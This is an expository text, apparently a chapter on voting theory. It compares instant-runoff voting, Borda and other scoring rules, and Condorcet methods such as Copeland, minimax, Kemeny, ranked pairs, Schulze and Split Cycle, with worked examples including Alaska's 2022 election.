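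In a larger example, the Alaska election, the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the plurality winner otherwise would have chosen Begich. But if the 47,419 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had ranked only Peltola, Palin would have beaten Begich by 63,621 to 53,810. That would have created a majority cycle, and Peltola would have won on first choices. Under that rule, these voters would therefore have had a reason not to rank a second choice.

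### Should core support count?

Many theorists think Alaska elected the wrong candidate in August 2022, because a majority preferred Begich to the winner. Supporters of instant-runoff voting reply that a winner needs core support, meaning a substantial number of voters who like that candidate best, as well as wide acceptability. Their case looks good if 49 voters rank A C B, 48 rank B C A and 3 rank C A B. C is the Condorcet winner, by 51 to 49 over A and 52 to 48 over B, but 97 of the 100 voters prefer someone else. Those voters may know little about C, who might have few allies once in office.

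The reply is less convincing for Begich, who had 28.5% of first choices to Palin's 31.3%. If 28.5% is too little core support, it is hard to see why 31.3% is enough. First-place totals also depend on who else is running. Without Palin, the same rankings would have given Begich 87,888 first choices.

Instant-runoff voting is an erratic way to reward core support. On the 55-voter profile it elects C, which has 10 first places, even though A has 18 and B has 12. To win, an option only has to avoid coming last in each round. Someone who thinks first choices should decide the winner has a better reason to support plurality.

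The rule also uses some voters' second choices and ignores others'. In Alaska, the second choices of Begich's voters helped decide the final. The second choices of the 34,078 Palin voters who ranked Begich second were never counted, because Palin stayed in until the end. This follows from later-no-harm, since a second choice that cannot hurt the first also cannot help a compromise candidate while the first is still in the race. Participation is not a decisive reason to prefer Condorcet methods, because they also suffer from the no-show paradox when there are four or more options.

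Rankings alone cannot show how much the missing core support matters. A voter who ranks A, then C, then B may think C is almost as good as A or almost as bad as B, and the ballot is the same either way. The argument for core support is about the strength of voters' preferences, so anyone who finds it convincing has a reason to ask voters for more than a ranking.

The dispute matters most for candidates who stand between two large camps and lose first choices to both. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated elections in which voters and candidates had positions on a line and every voter ranked all the candidates by distance. Condorcet winners were much closer to the middle voter than instant-runoff winners were. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, built similar models in which many voters ranked only some of the candidates, and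 most of the difference disappeared. A ballot that names only a candidate at one end gives the middle candidate no support against the candidate at the other end. But incomplete ballots do not always lead the two kinds of rule to the same winner. In Alaska, about 30% of the ballots named only one candidate, and instant runoff still eliminated the Condorcet winner first.

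## The Borda count and other scoring rules

Instant-runoff voting looks at one name on each ballot in each round. A scoring rule uses every position on every ballot in a single count. With $m$ options, a first place earns an option $s_1$ points, a second place $s_2$, and so on down to $s_m$ for last place, and the option with the most points wins. The list $(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m)$ is the rule's *scoring vector*:

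- Plurality has the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$.
- Antiplurality has $(1, \dots, 1, 0)$, so it elects the option with the fewest last places.
- The Borda count has $(m-1, m-2, \dots, 0)$, so each step up a ballot is worth one point.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between point values matter, so Borda with 3, 2 and 1 points always elects the same winner as Borda with 2, 1 and 0.

Some countries use scoring rules other than plurality. Slovenia uses Borda to fill two parliamentary seats for its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and Kiribati's legislature uses it to nominate candidates for president (Fox and Bruyns, 2025, *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*). Nauru elects its parliament with the Dowdall rule.

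A scoring rule satisfies monotonicity, participation and reinforcement as long as a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one. The reasons are much the same as for plurality.

### Why reinforcement leads to points

John Smith and Peyton Young proved in the 1970s that the scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *continuity*. Continuity requires that if a group of voters elects a single winner, adding enough copies of that group to any other group makes the same candidate the only winner. This excludes rules such as plurality with Borda as a tie-breaker. If A and B tie on first places in one group and A wins on the tie-break, while B has one more first place than A in a second group, then A cannot win the combined vote, however many copies of the first group are added, because B always has one more first place.

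The role of reinforcement is easiest to see geometrically. By anonymity, a profile of three options is a list of six numbers, one for each possible ranking, and pooling two groups adds their lists. If A wins in two profiles, reinforcement makes it win in their sum and in any multiple of either. The profiles in which A wins therefore form a convex region, and so do those in which B wins. The two regions overlap only where A and B tie, so a flat boundary separates them. A flat boundary is defined by a weighted sum of the six numbers, so each ballot adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B, regardless of the other ballots. By neutrality, that amount depends only on the places of A and B on the ballot, $i$ and $j$. Comparing three options at a time then shows that this amount is the difference between two fixed scores, $s_i - s_j$.

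As Endriss points out, this argument does not require points to decrease down the ballot, so first place need not be worth more than last. The version in Brams and Fishburn adds monotonicity, which excludes rules that give more points to lower places.

Young had already shown in 1974 that Borda is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and two further axioms. *Faithfulness* means that if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. *Cancellation* means that if every head-to-head comparison is a tie, all the options tie. Anonymity follows from these four axioms.

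Cancellation forces the gaps between points to be equal. Suppose one voter ranks A B C and another ranks C B A. Each pair of options is tied, so cancellation requires all three to tie. A has $s_1 + s_3$ points and B has $2s_2$, so $s_1 - s_2 = s_2 - s_3$. Similar profiles give the same result for longer ballots. Plurality violates cancellation because A and C each have a first place here and B has none. A supporter of plurality would reply that the two rankings still show that neither voter likes B best.

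### Borda as a sum of margins

An option earns one Borda point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Its Borda score $b(x)$ is therefore the total number of votes it would receive in head-to-head contests against all its rivals. With $n$ voters, the margin of x over y is twice the number who rank x above y, minus $n$. Adding the margins over all $m-1$ rivals gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \text{margin}(x, y) = 2b(x) - n(m-1).$$

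The right-hand side increases with $b(x)$, so ranking options by summed margin gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Borda therefore elects the option with the highest average margin against its rivals, which will matter when we discuss AI systems trained on pairwise comparisons.

On the 55-voter profile from the first section, E beats D by 1 vote, B by 11, C by 17 and A by 19, for a net margin of 48. D loses to E by 1 but beats B by 3, C by 31 and A by 19, for a net margin of 52. E beats every other option, but D wins under Borda because it beats C so heavily.

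The options' total margins sum to zero, since A's margin over B cancels B's margin over A. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its total is below average and it cannot win. Likewise, a Condorcet winner's total is above average, so it cannot come last. Smith proved that Borda is the only scoring rule that never ranks a Condorcet winner last. Reversing every ballot shows that it is also the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

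### Missing the Condorcet winner

Coming above average is not enough to win. Suppose 3 voters rank C A B, 2 rank A B C, 1 ranks A C B and 1 ranks B C A. C beats A by 4 to 3 and B by 4 to 3, so C is the Condorcet winner. The scores of A and C are

$$A: 3s_1 + 3s_2 + s_3, \qquad C: 3s_1 + 2s_2 + 2s_3.$$

A's lead over C is $s_2 - s_3$, so A outscores C whenever second place earns more than last place, and the two tie when those places earn the same, as under plurality. C therefore cannot be the sole winner under any scoring rule that never gives a lower place more points than a higher one. Brams and Fishburn trace this discovery to Condorcet, who used it against Borda's method.

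Examples of this kind, together with the Smith–Young theorem, imply that every Condorcet-consistent rule violates anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement or continuity. In practice, the violated axiom is nearly always reinforcement.

Under Borda, A has 9 points, C has 8 and B has 4. A leads because it beats B by 6 to 1, while C beats B only narrowly. Borda's supporters and Condorcet's disagree about whether the size of A's victory over B should affect the choice between A and C.

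Those who want a scoring rule have good reasons to choose Borda. If voters rank three options at random, Borda is more likely than any other scoring rule to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Donald Saari proved a more general result: any combination of rankings that Borda can produce as options drop out, however strange, can also occur under every other scoring rule. But these results compare Borda only with other scoring rules, and Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

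### Clones and buried rivals

Plurality can punish an option for having clones, while Borda can reward it. In the first section, Borda overruled a majority when 3 voters ranked A B C and 2 ranked B C A. If C is a clone of B, here called B2, the same ballots show a clone changing the winner:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A B | A B B2 |
| 2 | B A | B B2 A |
| Borda points | A 3, B 2 | B 7, A 6, B2 2 |

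B overtakes A because the clone adds one point to B on all five ballots but adds a point to A on only three.

Larger majorities are vulnerable too. If A beats B by a margin of $d$ among $n$ voters, B wins once it has more than $2d/(n-d)$ clones ranked below it. If 80 of 100 voters prefer A, four clones are enough, giving B 420 points to A's 400. A is safe only if every voter prefers A to B. A party that expects a Borda election therefore has a reason to nominate several similar candidates.

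In an example from Brams and Fishburn, adding a clone that finishes last reverses the Borda order of the other three candidates. If 3 voters rank C B A, 2 rank B A C and 2 rank A C B, C comes first with 8 points, B second with 7 and A last with 6. Adding D, a clone of A, immediately below A on every ballot changes the scores to A 13, B 12, C 11 and D 6.

The trick works only if A's supporters rank the clones as the party hopes. In the five-voter example, they can defeat it by ranking A B2 B, which gives A 6 points, B2 5 and B 4. This is also the standard way to manipulate a Borda election, in which voters rank their favourite's most serious rival last, whatever they think of it. When someone raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that he meant his method only for honest men.

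Burying a rival is risky if many voters do it. In Alaska's August 2022 election, the reported rankings give Begich 211,602 Borda points, Peltola 186,984.5 and Palin 167,162.5, if candidates left off a ballot share the remaining points equally. Borda would therefore have elected Begich, the Condorcet winner, whom instant-runoff voting eliminated. Suppose some of the 47,419 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had put Begich last to help Peltola. Once 22,220 of them had done so, Palin, their real last choice, would have overtaken Begich and won. Begich would have fallen below Peltola only after 24,618 had done so.

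Voters can also act strategically by leaving their ballots incomplete. If a first place earns full points even on a ballot that names nobody else, voters can help their favourite by leaving every rival off. Dividing the leftover points among the unranked options, as in the Alaska calculation, reduces this incentive. Another version gives one point to the lowest-ranked option on the ballot and counts up from there. This removes the incentive but gives less weight to people who rank only a few options.

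Fox and Bruyns applied five variants of Borda to the ballots from 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023. A candidate with a majority of first-place votes rarely lost, and under some variants never did. However, groups of voters could have got a better result by shortening their rankings or moving a compromise candidate to the top more often under the Borda variants than under instant-runoff voting. The voters in these elections were using instant-runoff rules, so the study cannot show how many would have buried a rival under Borda.

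### Maskin's case for Borda

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives a new argument for the Borda count. Arrow required a group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how voters rank those two options. Maskin accepts the usual reason for this condition, which is to prevent vote splitting, but thinks the condition is too strict because it stops a voting rule from considering how strongly people prefer one option to another.

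Suppose 45 voters rank A C B and 55 rank B A C. Borda elects A, with 145 points to B's 110. If the 45 voters change their ranking to A B C, Borda elects B, by 155 to 145. No voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B, so Borda violates Arrow's independence condition. Maskin argues that this change in the result is reasonable because a voter who ranks C between A and B probably sees a larger difference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

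The reasoning assumes that an observer who has not seen the ballots cannot tell the three options apart. Take any three levels of satisfaction a voter might get from the options. A and B are separated by the whole distance from highest to lowest if C has the middle level, but by only part of it if C has the highest or lowest. On average that part is half the distance, because C is equally likely to be at either end. This matches Borda's points, which count a difference of two places twice as much as a difference of one.

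Maskin therefore proposes *modified independence*, which requires the group's ranking of A and B to stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of options between them. He proves that Borda is the only continuous method of ranking all the options that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and *ranking consistency*. Ranking consistency is a much weaker version of reinforcement. It requires only that when separate groups produce exactly the same ranking without ties, their top option stays on top when they vote together. Instant-runoff voting satisfies all the conditions except modified independence.

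A key step in the proof uses the majority cycle from the first section, with one voter each for A B C, B C A and C A B. By symmetry, all three options tie. If the third voter then moves C from first place to last, that ballot becomes A B C. A is still one place above B on it, so under modified independence A and B must remain tied. B's two-place lead on one ballot therefore cancels A's one-place lead on each of the other two, just as it does under Borda.

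The same step is also a good reason to reject modified independence. After the change, two of the three voters rank A first, yet A only ties with B. So anyone who believes that an option ranked first by a majority should win must reject the condition, at least if the rule treats voters and options equally. In Maskin's own example, Borda also elects A even though 55 of the 100 voters rank B first.

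Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs methods for three options that satisfy modified independence and the usual fairness conditions but are far from Borda, so Maskin needs ranking consistency to exclude them. With four or more options, ranking consistency is unnecessary. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that, for any finite number of voters, only Borda, Borda in reverse and a rule that always declares a tie satisfy modified independence, anonymity and neutrality. Adding the Pareto property leaves only Borda. Maskin's own proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend his theorem to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits how much a small change in voters' preferences can affect the result.

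Maskin also argues that modified independence prevents spoilers, which is true only under his narrow definition of a spoiler. He treats an absent candidate as one that everybody ranks last, and a spoiler as one that changes the result when some voters move it from last place to first. In the five-voter example, A loses because B2 rises from last place to second on two ballots, but B2 isn't a spoiler under this definition because nobody ranks it first.

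Clones also undermine the argument about strength of preference. If everyone knows that B2 is a near-copy of B, its position between B and A shows nothing about how strongly a voter prefers B to A. Maskin answers that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows what the options will be, so it cannot tell the options apart. But the rule affects which options people put forward, so a society should expect clones if its rule lets parties gain by nominating them.

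Maskin's theorem is about ranking all the options, and he leaves open whether it extends to rules that only choose a winner. The theorem is most persuasive when nobody can add options strategically and a majority's first choice has no special claim to win. Those conditions are more plausible for a fixed list of policies than for a contested election.

### Eliminating by Borda score

Two old methods achieve Condorcet consistency by using Borda scores to decide which options to eliminate. The *Baldwin rule* removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores without it and repeats. The *Nanson rule* removes every option whose score is average or below, then recalculates and repeats.

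A Condorcet winner survives every round under either rule because it beats each remaining rival, which keeps its summed margins positive and its score above average. On the 55-voter profile, Nanson removes A, B and C in the first round, and E then beats D by 28 to 27. In the five-voter clone example, both rules remove B2 first and go on to elect A.

Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, prove that a rule that eliminates options by Borda score is Condorcet-consistent exactly when it never removes an option with an above-average score. If a rule did remove such an option, they could construct another profile, with scores in the same proportions, in which that option was the Condorcet winner. They also mention that the University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used these methods, and that Marquette gave up its version in 1933 because the counting was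 too complicated.

Elimination brings back some of the problems of instant-runoff voting. The first row of this table shows a majority cycle among 23 voters, and the other rows each show the result under Baldwin's method after a small change.

| Ballots | Borda scores | Goes out first | Result under Baldwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A B C, 9 B C A, 6 C A B, 3 A C B | C 24, B 23, A 22 | A | B beats C, 14 to 9 |
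| The last three voters move B above C | B 26, A 22, C 21 | C | A beats B, 14 to 9 |
| Instead, a clone A2 joins; 12 voters prefer A to A2 and 11 prefer A2 | C 39, A 34, A2 33, B 32 | B | C beats both A and A2, 15 to 8 |

In the second row, B loses because three voters moved it up, so Baldwin is not monotonic. In the third, adding a clone of A changes the winner from B to C, so Baldwin also violates independence of clones. The clone in the five-voter example did not change the winner because every voter ranked it below the original, so Baldwin eliminated it in the first round.

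Goto and Nakada also show that no rule of this kind satisfies reinforcement. Suppose one group has 4 voters each for B A C, C B A and A C B. All three options have the same Borda score, so they tie. In a second group, 3 voters rank A B C, 2 rank B C A and 1 ranks C A B. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 4 to 2. Reinforcement requires A to win when the groups vote together. Instead, C is eliminated again and B beats A by 10 to 8, because the first group prefers B to A by 8 to 4 despite the tie in Borda scores.

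Their characterization therefore keeps Young's neutrality and cancellation but applies the other axioms to one round at a time. If two groups would each eliminate an option, they must also eliminate it when they vote together. A lone voter's favourite must survive the first round. After each elimination, the rule must start afresh with the remaining options. Stated precisely, these conditions single out a family of rules that eliminate by Borda score, all of them Condorcet-consistent, although none of the axioms is defined in terms of Borda scores or Condorcet winners. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) gives a version for Baldwin that assumes more, including that all options tie whenever their Borda scores are equal.

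Baldwin is the only rule in the family that guarantees that if two groups agree on at least one option to eliminate, they will eliminate exactly the options they agree on when they vote together. Nanson is the only one whose first round always eliminates an option that ties head to head with every other. The two rules can elect different options. In the first row of the table, B's score of 23 is exactly average, so Nanson removes it along with A and elects C, while Baldwin removes only A and elects B.

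## Condorcet methods that count defeats: Copeland, minimax and Kemeny

Condorcet-consistent rules can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, usually because the strongest options form a majority cycle. Any choice then goes against some majority. The Baldwin and Nanson rules use Borda scores to choose a winner, while Copeland, minimax and Kemeny use the defeats themselves, each with a different criterion for which defeats matter least.

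Small groups choosing among many options lack a Condorcet winner more often than American elections with ranked ballots do. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of only two such elections without a Condorcet winner, out of more than 300. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, examined 22,477 online polls with an average of 27 voters and ten options, and 27% had no Condorcet winner. Some of those polls probably had a head-to-head tie instead of a cycle, since ties are common in small groups.

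### A four-option example

Suppose that four options have these head-to-head results:

| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | C by 9, B by 5 | D by 13 |
| B | C by 11, D by 3 | A by 5 |
| C | D by 7 | B by 11, A by 9 |
| D | A by 13 | C by 7, B by 3 |

D beats A, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, so all four belong to one cycle.

Ballots that produce these margins are easy to find. Two voters with the rankings A B C D and D C A B add 2 to A's margin over B and cancel out on every other pair. McGarvey used such pairs of ballots in 1953 to show that any pattern of wins and losses can occur, and Debord extended the result to the sizes of the margins in 1987. If every voter ranks all the options, the only restriction is that the margins must be all odd or all even, like the number of voters. Here they are odd, so we can start with a single ballot, A B C D, and add 22 pairs of ballots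 to correct its margins, for a total of 45 voters.

Copeland, minimax and Kemeny, like Borda, use only the margins. Ding and colleagues prove that, for complete rankings, a rule does this exactly when it satisfies two axioms. The first is that two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out. The second is that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, it makes no difference which of them swaps the two. Instant-runoff voting violates the second. Suppose 37 voters rank A C B, 3 rank A B C, 32 rank B C A and 28 rank C B A. C is eliminated and B wins. If three of the B C A voters move C above B, C wins, but if the three A B C voters make the same swap instead, B still wins. People who think first choices deserve extra weight will not mind this, and they have a reason to reject all the rules in this section.

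### Copeland

The *Copeland rule* elects the option with the most head-to-head wins. In the example, A and B tie with two wins each. The rule ignores margins, so it cannot separate them, although A's one defeat is by a much larger margin than B's.

Such ties are typical. In a cycle of three options, each has one win. With four options, no Condorcet winner and no head-to-head ties, the six contests produce six wins and no option has more than two, so at least two options share the lead. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) reports simulations of 10,000 elections without a Condorcet winner for each number of options from three to ten. Copeland produced a tie in 8,656 of the elections with five options and in 5,041 of those with ten. The paper argues that any tie-breaker would be used so often that it would amount to a different rule.

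Holliday proposes such a rule for elections with four finalists, like Alaska's. It elects the candidate with the most wins and, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest defeat, which in the example is B. When there are at most four candidates and no two margins are equal, this is the only margin-based rule that satisfies Holliday's five axioms. One axiom requires a single winner, which excludes Copeland. Another, *win dominance*, prevents a candidate Y from winning if some candidate X beats Y and also beats every candidate Y beats by at least as much. Holliday considers this the least compelling of the five because it can exclude a candidate whose defeats are all narrow.

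Copeland also violates independence of clones. As *Cloning in Elections* (2014) explains, adding a clone, or near-copy, of an option gives an extra win to every option that beats the original and an extra defeat to every option that loses to it. In the example, A and B are tied, but a clone of D gives B a third win, so B is elected alone. A clone of A instead elects A or the clone, because whichever of them beats the other has three wins while B still has two.

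### Minimax

*Minimax* elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats in the example are 13 for A, 11 for C, 7 for D and 5 for B, so B wins.

Both Copeland and minimax can be understood as choosing the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. Under Copeland, the distance is the number of head-to-head results that would have to be reversed, which is one each for A and B. Under minimax, it is the number of new voters who would have to turn out and rank the option first. B needs 6, D needs 8, C needs 12 and A needs 14.

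The case for minimax is strongest with three options, where it is the rule that Condorcet proposed in 1785: if the majorities form a cycle, disregard the weakest one. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, with three options, minimax avoids the no-show paradox. They also prove that any other Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the paradox must choose among the minimax winners, provided that duplicating every ballot never changes the rule's result.

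Minimax satisfies positive involvement with any number of options if it measures defeats by margins. A new ballot that ranks the winner first reduces each of the winner's defeats by one vote, and no other option's worst defeat can shrink by more than that. Some versions of minimax instead measure a defeat by the number of votes on the winning side. These versions violate positive involvement, and they can give a different result when voters leave options unranked. This occasionally happens in real elections. Ding and colleagues find that in a 2021 election for the Minneapolis City Council, minimax elects Arab if it uses margins and Worlobach if it uses winning votes.

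The main objection to minimax is that it can elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option head to head. Suppose that of 27 voters, nine rank A, B and C in the order A B C, nine in the order B C A and nine in the order C A B. Of the same 27 voters, 14 put D below all three and 13 put D above all three. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 9, while all three beat D by 14 to 13, a margin of 1. Minimax elects D because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though more than half the voters rank it last.

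The same ballots show that minimax violates independence of clones. Every voter ranks A, B and C next to one another, so they are clones. If A were the only clone to stand, it would beat D by 14 to 13. When B and C also stand, D wins because each clone loses heavily to another clone.

*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) acknowledges that minimax can elect such losers, but rejects the axioms that forbid it. This position has some merit, because D needs only two more supporters to become the Condorcet winner, while each of the others needs ten. But a majority of voters prefer A, B and C to D, and they lose only because they disagree about which of the three is best, so the objection to vote splitting under plurality applies here too.

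*The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that a Condorcet-consistent rule that never elects a Condorcet loser must either violate positive involvement or allow ties that a few extra voters cannot always break in favour of a given tied option.

### Kemeny

The *Kemeny rule* ranks all the options, and the top option wins. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs of options that each ballot puts in the opposite order, then adds up the counts from all the ballots. The ranking with the lowest total is the Kemeny ranking.

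Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why the Kemeny ranking can be calculated from the margins. If a ranking matches the majority's preference between two options, it disagrees only with the voters in the minority. If it matches the minority's preference instead, it disagrees with the majority, and the number of disagreements rises by the margin. The best ranking is therefore the one that overrides majorities with the smallest total margin.

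In the example, the ranking D A B C overrides C's win over D, by 7 votes, and B's win over D, by 3, for a total of 10. The best ranking with B first is B D A C, which overrides A's win over B, by 5, and C's win over D, by 7, for a total of 12. The best ranking with A first overrides 13, and the best with C first overrides 23, so Kemeny elects D. Any ranking has at least 111 disagreements with the 45 ballots described above. Adding the overridden margins gives 121 disagreements for D A B C and 123 for B D A C.

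D is a surprising winner, since it loses to two of its three rivals. It comes first because the full ranking preserves D's win over A, which is the heaviest defeat, along with both of A's wins. This cannot happen with only three options, because Kemeny then overrides the weakest majority in the cycle and elects the same option as minimax.

Kemeny always ranks a Condorcet winner first and a Condorcet loser last, so it never elects a Condorcet loser. This follows from a more general result. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) proves that if every option in one group beats every option outside it, every Kemeny ranking places the whole group above the others. In the 27-voter election, Kemeny ranks D last and produces a three-way tie for first.

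But Kemeny is sensitive to clones. If D2, a clone of D, joins the four-option example, any ranking that puts D and D2 above B and C overrides two wins for B and two for C, so the total doubles from 10 to 20. The ranking B C D D2 A overrides only A's wins over B and C, a total of 14, so B replaces D as the winner. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, two Condorcet methods that discard some defeats, avoid this problem. Kemeny is also hard to compute when there are many options. Peters proves, with a construction found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

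### The Young–Levenglick theorem

The best-known argument for Kemeny is that it reconciles Condorcet's approach with reinforcement, the main advantage of scoring rules. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that it is the only rule for producing rankings that satisfies three axioms:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Reinforcement for rankings: if two groups have at least one winning ranking in common, the winning rankings for the combined group are exactly the ones they share.
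- A Condorcet axiom about neighbours: if a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking puts y immediately above x. If x and y tie head to head and are neighbours in a winning ranking, swapping them gives another winning ranking.

The last axiom is stronger than Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner ranked anywhere but first would beat the option immediately above it, which the axiom rules out.

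Kemeny satisfies all three. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the number of disagreements only for that pair, so if the less popular neighbour comes first, swapping them always improves the ranking. Reinforcement holds because disagreements add up across groups. If a ranking has the fewest disagreements in each of two groups, it also has the fewest in the combined group, and any ranking that ties with it there must also have the fewest in each group.

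The harder part is showing that no other rule satisfies the axioms. If every margin is zero, then under the Condorcet axiom any two adjacent candidates in a ranking can swap places, so all rankings must tie. By reinforcement, adding a set of ballots whose margins are all zero does not change the result, so the rule can depend only on the margins.

Now take a cycle in which A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1. We can split these margins into two parts:

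1. An even cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1 each. The Condorcet axiom excludes A C B, B A C and C B A, because each puts an option immediately above one that beats it. By symmetry, the other three rankings, A B C, B C A and C A B, must tie.
2. The remaining margins, in which A beats B by 4, B beats C by 2, and A and C tie. Here the Condorcet axiom leaves only A B C. For example, B C A would allow C and A to change places, but the result, B A C, puts B immediately above A.

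A B C is the only ranking that wins in both parts, so by reinforcement it is the unique winner for the full cycle. It is also the Kemeny ranking, since it overrides only C's win over A, which has a margin of 1. For four or more options, Young and Levenglick use a geometric argument like the one for scoring rules.

Neutrality and reinforcement alone do not single out Kemeny's rule. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a rule that squares the number of disagreements with each ballot and minimizes the sum. This rule satisfies both axioms but can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Kemeny had proposed both the unsquared rule, as a median of the voters' rankings, and the squared rule, as a mean, without choosing between them. Condorcet's principle gave Young and Levenglick a reason to prefer the median. Young later gave another reason, showing that the median is the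 ranking most likely to be correct under a particular model of independent voter errors.

The theorem does not imply reinforcement for winners, because two groups can agree on a winner without agreeing on a ranking. Consider these two groups:

| Group | Ballots | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, 5 voters | 3 A B C, 2 B C A | A B C |
| Second, 10 voters | 4 A C B, 3 C B A, 3 B A C | A C B |
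| Both together | all 15 ballots | B A C |

A wins in each group, but B wins when the groups vote together, because B then beats both A and C by 8 to 7. The groups share no winning ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply.

No Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy reinforcement for winners, so Kemeny is neither better nor worse than the others on this axiom. The theorem is a strong argument for Kemeny when a group needs a complete ranking, such as an order of priority for several projects. A group that needs only one winner has much less reason to care whether the order of the losers stays the same when groups combine.

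## Condorcet methods that discard defeats: ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle

Ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and Split Cycle deal with majority cycles by discarding some of the defeats in them. They compare the sizes of defeats, but they don't count defeats as Copeland does or add up margins as Kemeny does. Holliday notes that all three rules agree with minimax when there are three options and no head-to-head ties. If the three options form a cycle, the rules discard its smallest defeat.

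Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, found such a cycle in the 2007 Glasgow council election, in the Govan ward. Voters ranked eleven candidates for four seats, but the same ballots can also determine a single winner. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. All three beat every other candidate. Plurality and instant-runoff voting would have elected Hunter, and a two-round runoff would have elected Flanagan. Discarding the smallest defeat in the cycle, Dornan's 21-vote loss to Hunter, elects Dornan.

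With four options, cycles can overlap, and the rules may discard different defeats. In the four-option example, D beats A by 13, B beats C by 11, A beats C by 9, C beats D by 7, A beats B by 5 and B beats D by 3.

### Three procedures

*Ranked pairs*, which Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the defeats from largest to smallest. It accepts each one unless accepting it would complete a cycle with defeats already accepted.

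| Defeat | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| D over A | 13 | Accept |
| B over C | 11 | Accept |
| A over C | 9 | Accept |
| C over D | 7 | Skip, because D beats A and A beats C |
| A over B | 5 | Accept |
| B over D | 3 | Skip, because D beats A and A beats B |

The accepted defeats produce the ranking D A B C, so D wins. Kemeny gives the same ranking here, and *p-orderings* (2025) shows how the two rules are related. Suppose we raise each margin to the power $p$ before finding the Kemeny ranking. With $p = 1$, we get the ordinary Kemeny ranking. As $p$ grows, one large defeat eventually outweighs all the smaller ones combined, and we get the ranked pairs ranking.

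The *Schulze rule* compares chains of defeats. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and x finishes above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. In the example, B finishes above every rival:

| Rival | Strongest chain from B | Strongest chain to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | B C D A, strength 7 | A B, strength 5 |
| C | B C, strength 11 | C D A B, strength 5 |
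| D | B C D, strength 7 | D A B, strength 5 |

Only A beats B head to head, so every chain to B ends with that 5-vote defeat and has a strength of at most 5. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the rule as a repair of minimax. The two rules agreed in almost 99% of simulated elections. Debian, the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties have used Schulze's rule, and he counts more than 200 organizations that use it today.

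*Split Cycle* disregards the smallest defeat in every cycle. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, developed the rule, although Steve Eppley and Jobst Heitzig had described close variants on a mailing list in the early 2000s. The example has three cycles:

- D beats A, A beats C, and C beats D. The smallest defeat is C's win over D, by 7.
- D beats A, A beats B, and B beats D. The smallest is B's win over D, by 3.
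- D beats A, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D. The smallest is A's win over B, by 5.

Without those three defeats, A still loses to D, and C still loses to A and B. B and D are undefeated, so they tie. At least one option is always undefeated, because removing a defeat from every cycle leaves no cycles among the remaining defeats.

*Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) describes the idea behind these rules as "immunity to majority complaints". If B wins, A's supporters can complain that a majority prefers A, by 5 votes. But anyone who would replace B with A for that reason has a stronger reason to replace A with D, which beats A by 13, then D with C, which beats D by 7, and then C with B, which beats C by 11. D's supporters can give similar answers to anyone who prefers B or C. A's supporters have no such answer to D's 13-vote win, and C's have none to B's 11-vote win. Ranked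 pairs and Schulze always choose from the options that Split Cycle leaves undefeated, so here they disagree only about B and D.

### Why clones make no difference

Adding D2, a clone of D, to the four-option example changed Kemeny's winner from D to B. The three rules in this section are unaffected, because a second defeat of the same size adds nothing to the first. Ranked pairs accepts the wins of D and D2 over A and skips every win by B or C over D or D2, so D or D2 wins. Schulze still elects B, because every path to B goes through A's 5-vote win. Split Cycle still leaves B tied with at least one of D and D2.

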